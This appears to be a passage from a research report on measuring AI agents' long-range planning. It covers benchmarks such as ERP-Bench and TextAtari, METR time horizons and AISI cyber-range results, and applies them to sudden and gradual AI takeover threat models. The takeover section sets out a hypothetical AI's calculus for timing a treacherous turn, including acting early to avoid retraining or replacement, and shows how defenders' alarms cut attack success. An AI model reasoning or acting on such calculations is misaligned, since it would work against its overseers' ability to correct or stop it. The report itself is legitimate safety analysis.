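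A simulated business gives a more exact count of choices. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) introduces ERP-Bench, a set of 300 tasks in Odoo, a program that companies use to manage orders, stock and production. The agent receives customers' orders and decides what to buy, from which suppliers, and what to make. It must meet deadlines and respect limits on stock, suppliers and factory capacity, usually while spending as little as possible. A solver finds the best possible result for each task in advance, and a program compares the agent's final records with that result.

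Agents obeyed every constraint in 25.9% of attempts and matched the best possible result in 17.4%. When they obeyed every constraint, they averaged 93.4 out of 100 for closeness to the optimum. Most failures therefore came from breaking a constraint rather than from choosing an allowed but suboptimal plan.

The solver needs an average of 20 decision variables to describe an easy task, 79 for a medium one and 97 for a hard one. Agents that worked by writing code solved 70.5% of the easy tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with 22.3% of the hard ones. Success fell as the numbers of decision variables, constraints, purchase orders and production orders rose.

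This supports the idea that tasks with more choices are harder, but it doesn't isolate the effect of choices. The generator raises several of these numbers together and also tightens supply, and the correlations don't control for human time. Rana and Ivanov also looked at how many levels of parts a product has, since some parts are made from other parts. The number of levels had almost no correlation with success, but the generator hardly varied it. It also doesn't measure sequential depth, because an agent can look up all the levels before it orders anything.

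ERP-Bench also tested the same tasks through different interfaces. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 60.7% of them at least once when it worked through code, 44.3% through a browser tool, and 38.3% when it clicked and typed from screenshots. A measure based on the agent's own error and recovery rates could predict the 22-point difference between code and screenshots, because the interface affects how often the agent makes mistakes and whether it notices them. A count of the business decisions in the plan could not, since the orders, suppliers and best possible results were identical.

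Benchmarks like this could provide a fair test at low cost. Experts spent about 40 hours describing and reviewing business processes, which Rana and Ivanov turned into 29 types of task. A program generated the 300 tasks from these in about 11 minutes, and it could vary the number of choices and the number of constraints separately. Timing people on the tasks would probably be the largest expense.

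### Strategy against opponents

ERP-Bench is not open-ended, because its solver can find the best result only if the benchmark's designers have described every option in advance. For the same reason, it leaves out negotiation and persuasion. Games add opponents, but most also have a fixed list of moves.

*TextAtari* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) turns 23 Atari games into text. A program reads the game's memory and describes the situation in sentences, and a language model replies with a move. The benchmark allows games of up to 100,000 steps, but the researchers stopped each one at 1,000 to save money. They tested three small open models, which did much worse than human players. Much larger models are now available, so the scores are of limited use.

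| | ERP-Bench | OSWorld 2.0 | TextAtari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Planning a company's purchases and production | Everyday and professional computer work | Playing Atari games from text descriptions |
| Length | Up to 400 turns | Median of 1.6 hours for a person | 1,000 moves, or about 3 minutes of play |
| Number of choices | 20 to 97 decision variables, depending on difficulty | No fixed number | One per move |
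| Options at each choice | Suppliers, quantities and dates, within limits | Anything the software allows | A fixed list of moves |
| Reversibility | Only the final records count | Varies by task | The agent can't take back a move |
| Other agents | None | Incoming messages and, in some tasks, a simulated user | Opponents in some games |
| Result | Optimal in 17.4% of attempts | Best system completes 20.6% of tasks | Well below human players |
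| Main difficulty | Obeying every constraint | Keeping track of information | Keeping track of the game and planning ahead |

The three environments differ in so many ways that comparing their scores can't show which property matters. They also have no common unit of length. *TextAtari* estimates that 100,000 steps would take a person about a week, based on how long people need for tasks with far fewer steps. But its program produces about five descriptions a second, so 100,000 moves would last about five and a half hours.

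The games within *TextAtari* are easier to compare because *TextAtari* caps each one at the same number of moves. In Breakout, the player keeps hitting a ball to knock out bricks, while in Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to do several things in the right order before earning any points. If a model does worse relative to human players in Montezuma's Revenge than in Breakout, the number of moves can't be the reason. But the games also differ in how much they depend on timing, so this comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of the plan's structure either.

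*Agentick* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test. It contains 37 small grid tasks and varies the difficulty of many of them through structural features. In one task, the agent explores nested rooms, with more levels of nesting in the harder versions. Other tasks change two features at once, such as a maze that gets larger and has more dead ends. To separate these effects, researchers could add dead ends to a maze of fixed size. An agent that enters a dead end only has to walk back, so this would test the effect of detours. The box-pushing task would be more suitable for testing irreversible mistakes.

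Larger strategy games would allow similar experiments. In NetHack, a dungeon exploration game, the game ends when the player's character dies, and the rules forbid returning to an earlier save. Researchers could keep the agent, the dungeon and the available moves the same, and vary only whether the agent may restore an earlier save. The difference in success would measure the effect of irreversibility.

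In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders at the same time, so each player commits before knowing whether an ally will keep a promise. To measure how much it hurts an agent to commit without knowing one rival's plans, researchers could show it that rival's orders before it writes its own and see how much more often it wins.

A more basic problem with duration is that it does not measure an opponent's strength. A game of chess may take about as long against a beginner as against a grandmaster, but the chance of winning is very different. The typical number of moves in a game and the number of legal options at each turn are also about the same, so counting them would not distinguish the two games either.

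How often a player can recover from a mistake depends on the opponent. Suppose a player has a 5% chance of making a serious mistake on each of 40 moves. Against a weak opponent who exploits 10% of these mistakes, the player gets through the game without a decisive one 82% of the time. Against a strong opponent who exploits 80%, the figure falls to 20%, even though the player's error rate is the same. A good measure for open-ended strategy therefore has to reflect what other agents will do after a mistake, which an evaluator can estimate only against particular opponents.

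### Grading the measures

The table grades each measure on how well it suits open-ended strategy, how hard it is to obtain and how strong the evidence is that it predicts success.

| Measure | Validity for open-ended strategy | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Low: ignores opponents and recovery | High: people have to attempt every task | Strong for software tasks, weaker elsewhere |
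| Required number of steps | Low: counts trivial steps | Low | Mixed: the effect differs greatly between kinds of task |
| Sequential depth | Moderate: counts every round equally | Low: up to 32 runs per task | Moderate: predicts failure among tasks with equal work |
| Consequential choices | High, if the evaluator knows the options | High: hundreds of reruns for each run | Moderate: advice at these choices raised success |
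| Branching factor | Low: nobody has listed the options | Low in games, undefined elsewhere | Weak: tree size predicts little |
| Lookahead depth, as effective horizon | Low: requires every state of the game | High | Strong in small video games |
| Irreversible steps and recovery | High: can include opponents' responses | Moderate: expert ratings and reruns | Indirect: METR tested irreversibility only as part of a total |
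| Commitment under uncertainty | High: includes facts that the agent lacks | High: the evaluator has to know those facts | Weak: few direct tests |

Duration has the best evidence because it predicts results on METR's tasks, even for task families that were not used to fit the model. It predicts less well outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time had little correlation with AI success on questions about videos. They also cite Mertens and colleagues, who found the same in 2026 across a wide range of economically relevant tasks. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that human time may not be the best measure of tasks for robots.

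METR's trend might still hold if duration were no longer the unit. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their estimates of each system's ability without converting them into human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's time horizons (R² = 0.996). This suggests that METR's chart tracks a general ability to do this kind of task. Human time makes that ability easy to understand, but another property of the tasks that predicted difficulty better could replace it as the scale.

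Irreversible steps and recovery look like the most promising measures to add to duration for strategy. Together they can explain why an agent fails after a decision it could have changed, why the same plan is harder through a different interface, and why a stronger opponent makes a game harder. They are less convenient than duration because the evaluator has to estimate them for a particular agent in a particular setting. A list of irreversible steps alone would be easier to produce, but it would miss mistakes that the agent could repair and doesn't.

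The existing tests don't show whether this combination, or sequential depth, would predict success better than duration. Huang and colleagues didn't control for human time, and Kwa and colleagues didn't test irreversible mistakes separately.

METR could start by measuring the depth of the 228 tasks in its newer suite. With Huang and colleagues' method, this would take at most 7,296 runs, or 32 per task. METR would have to use stronger models for tasks the two measuring models never solve. It could then add depth and its existing ratings of irreversible mistakes to Nguyen and Fithian's equation, and check whether either improves predictions for families of tasks the model has not seen.

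## What the measures imply for AI takeover plans

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over the world against people's wishes. Kwa and colleagues connect the time horizon to harm on this scale. They "cannot rule out" that a system with a 50% success rate on one-month tasks (167 working hours) could transform society, "potentially including the ability for catastrophic harm". In 2025 their central forecast for such a system was mid-2029, or around 2027 if the faster progress of 2024 and 2025 continued.

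They had two reasons for choosing a month. Ngo had written that a one-month AGI would surpass people at tasks such as founding startups and making scientific discoveries, and new employees take roughly a month to start producing value. Both reasons concern economic usefulness, not the ability to carry out a plan that people are trying to stop.

A time horizon probably overstates the chance that a single attempt at a sudden takeover would succeed, because a single mistake rarely has serious consequences in METR's tasks. But a gradual takeover might not require a one-month horizon.

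### Sudden and gradual takeover

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a sudden takeover that he calls the treacherous turn. An AI cooperates while it is weak, because people would otherwise switch it off or change it, and acts against them only once it is too strong for them to stop. If the attempt fails, the AI has revealed its aims and probably won't get another chance.

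Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a more gradual loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). People train AI systems to pursue what can be measured, such as profits or reported satisfaction, and slowly lose the ability to steer towards what they really want. Some systems may also seek influence, and gain it by being useful. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI system plans a takeover. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and customers, and this dependence weakens as AI does more of the work.

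The table shows how each measure changes the danger that a time horizon suggests.

| Measure | Sudden takeover | Gradual takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential choices | Raises it: years of ordinary work contain few choices that matter | Raises it: no single choice has to go right |
| Irreversible steps and recovery | Lowers it: a failed attempt is probably final | Either: an AI system can fail and try again, but people can also take back control |
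| Lookahead depth | Lowers it: the AI has to predict how people will respond | Raises it: each gain pays off immediately |
| Commitment under uncertainty | Lowers it: the AI can't fully test the plan beforehand | Raises it: people hand over control before they know the combined effect |

### One attempt

A treacherous turn might come after years of cooperation, during which the AI could make many mistakes in its ordinary work without affecting the plan. Applying METR's curve to the whole period would therefore give a misleading chance of success, close to zero. The turn itself could be short, and for that part the curve probably overestimates the AI's chance of success. Suppose the turn takes 20 steps, with a 2% chance of a mistake at each. An AI that repairs 90% of its mistakes succeeds 96% of the time, but one that can't repair any succeeds 67% of the time.

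The AI also has to decide when to act. Suppose success is worth 100 to it, failure is worth nothing, and its chance of success is 40% now but would be 70% in a year. Acting now is worth 40 on average. Waiting is worth more if the chance that its developer replaces or retrains it before then is below about 43%. Frequent replacement gives such a system a reason to act early, even though its odds are worse. If it could not wait, and cooperating indefinitely were worth more than 40 to it, it would do better not to act at all.

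A takeover plan can be dangerous even if it is unlikely to succeed. METR's usual 50% success threshold is convenient for comparing systems, but a 5% chance of a takeover would be alarming. Under METR's curve with a slope *β* of 1, a system with a 16-hour horizon would complete about 9% of one-month tasks.

Bostrom's AI gets one attempt, but there may be many AI systems. If 20 systems each made an independent attempt with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64%. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, because people would respond to the first failure. How much they learned from it, and how quickly they acted, would affect the total risk more than any one system's time horizon.

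### Many small gains

A gradual takeover could last decades, but each task an AI system takes over might last only a few hours. The length of the whole process is therefore a poor guide to the time horizon it requires. A company that finds an error in accounts prepared by its AI system will probably correct the error and keep the system, so the system can recover from many mistakes.

The outcome depends more on how often people notice that they have handed over too much and reverse it. Suppose that each year people hand over 10% of the work they still control and take back 5% of what AI systems control. The AI systems' share then settles at two thirds, where the two flows are equal. If people take back only 1% a year, it settles at 91%.

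This simple model assumes that taking work back stays equally easy, which is unlikely. An organisation that automates one of its 20 departments can reverse the decision with help from the other 19. After it has automated all of them and the experienced staff have left, there may be nobody who knows how to do the work. The count of irreversible steps would still be zero, because each handover was reversible when it happened. An evaluator therefore has to consider the steps in combination, as with deleting two backups. They could estimate how long it would take the organisation to become able to run without any of its AI systems.

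The two kinds of takeover can also occur together. In Christiano's account, influence-seeking systems may spread gradually until a crisis sets off a sudden failure that people can't recover from. By then, AI systems may control so much that a final move requires few risky steps. Estimating the danger of that move alone would leave out the years of small gains that made it easy.

### What an opponent adds

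A ten-move plan with no opponent has one path. If an opponent has five possible replies to each move, the plan can unfold in nearly 10 million ways (5^10). A planner doesn't have to prepare for all of them, because it can wait for each reply before choosing its next move. But waiting takes at least ten rounds and gives the opponent time to act. The opponent can also conceal the facts that matter, which makes waiting less valuable.

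The planner could instead look for a move that leaves the opponent no useful reply. A sudden takeover is attractive because it removes most of the plan's branches in this way, but its success then depends almost entirely on one irreversible step.

Opponents also exploit mistakes, so the same error rate does more damage against a stronger opponent, as in the earlier game example. In a real conflict, one mistake can also put people on guard and make every later step harder. But people make mistakes too, and a slow or confused response could let a poor plan succeed.

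A gradual takeover may face little or no organised opposition, because each employer, customer or official who hands work to an AI system may benefit from doing so, even if most people would oppose the final result. This is a reason to think it could succeed with much less strategic skill than a sudden takeover.

### Whether longer-range strategy helps

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that superior intelligence gives little advantage in long-range strategy. In their view, the real world is so unpredictable that forecasts get worse the further ahead they look, until even the most sophisticated model does no better than a simple rule. In weather forecasting, one of their examples, elaborate computer models help for days or weeks ahead but much less beyond that.

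Barak and Edelman also object to imagining a contest between AI and unaided people. They argue that the relevant contest is between an AI that pursues its own long-term goals and people who have AI tools for short-term work, such as writing software and securing networks. They compare a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers to one run entirely by AI, and they expect the AI engineers to be much more useful than the AI chief executive.

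As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite intelligence scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Doctors averaged 1.2, though they earned a third as much. If raw intelligence were the key to long-range decisions, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the very top of the scale.

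This is weak evidence. Companies also choose chief executives for their experience and social skills, so the best candidates needn't have the highest scores. In the same data, executives' scores rise with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above the mean at the smallest companies to 0.85 at the largest. If larger companies require longer-range decisions, this trend supports the opposite conclusion.

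Barak and Edelman also argue that long-range strategy is hard to learn by trial and error. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, 12% of 20-step attempts reach the end, but only 0.5% of 50-step attempts do, so a program that gets feedback only at the end has little to learn from. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, which is impossible in the real world. The essay dates from the time of GPT-3, and AI time horizons on software tasks have since grown from seconds to many hours. But software is a favourable case, because developers can reset a computer and let an agent try again.

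One reader replied that an AI needs only one long-range strategy that gives it a significant advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists. This is a fair objection to the confident title, but the essay claims only that its conclusions are more likely true than false. Another reader rejected the division between short-term and long-term work. Scientists also pursue long programmes, such as Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman completed.

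The argument is strongest against plans that require deep lookahead. It is weaker against a sudden takeover that requires predicting only a short conflict, and has almost no force against gradual gains that each bring an immediate benefit. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at hacking and engineering, which could matter more than grand strategy. Their defence also depends on people having trustworthy AI tools. If those tools had the same faults as the system they were supposed to contain, people would have less help than Barak and Edelman assume.

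### A 32-step simulated attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI systems on simulated attacks on computer networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

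No defenders were active in these tests, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. A model could therefore keep retrying a failed step until it used up its budget. This makes the simulation closer to the database migration with a backup than to a treacherous turn.

Even so, the results suggest that duration doesn't fully capture how hard a task is. In AISI's separate set of self-contained tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks longer than eight hours. If its true success rate on a ten-hour task is 95%, METR's curve with a slope of 1 predicts about 90% at 20 hours, well above the 30% and 60% that AISI observed for the two versions. One possible reason is that the simulated attack requires a model to combine many skills in sequence. However, each result comes from only ten attempts, and the 20-hour figure is an estimate.

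AISI also scores partial progress. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Since three of its attempts reached the end, the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps. The score doesn't show why those seven stopped. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out, a model may stall because one step is too hard or because it can't sustain a long plan. In a takeover, help with one difficult step might be enough in the first case but not in the second.

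By July, GPT-5.6 Sol was close to completing the whole simulation, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. It then failed every attempt at a harder simulation, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted route to the goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that both models succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

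Zero Energy is closer to open-ended strategy because its designers didn't lay out a path in advance. Success on 32 planned steps evidently didn't guarantee success without a planned path, although the stronger security may also explain GPT-5.6 Sol's failure. The Astra results weaken any claim that AI systems can carry out only plans that somebody has already mapped out. But a setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, and AISI had disabled their safeguards.

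Zero Energy included automated protection, but no security team and no human or AI incident response (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

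AISI could measure the effect of an opponent by running the same simulation with and without defenders. Even occasional alarms could greatly reduce a model's success rate. Suppose a model completes a 32-step attack 60% of the time without defenders, and each step has a separate 2% chance of raising an alarm. If defenders stop the attack at the first alarm, the model succeeds 31% of the time. With a 5% chance of an alarm at each step, it succeeds 12% of the time. If AISI had timed the experts without defenders, the human time for the attack would be the same in all three cases, and so would the success rate that METR's curve predicts.
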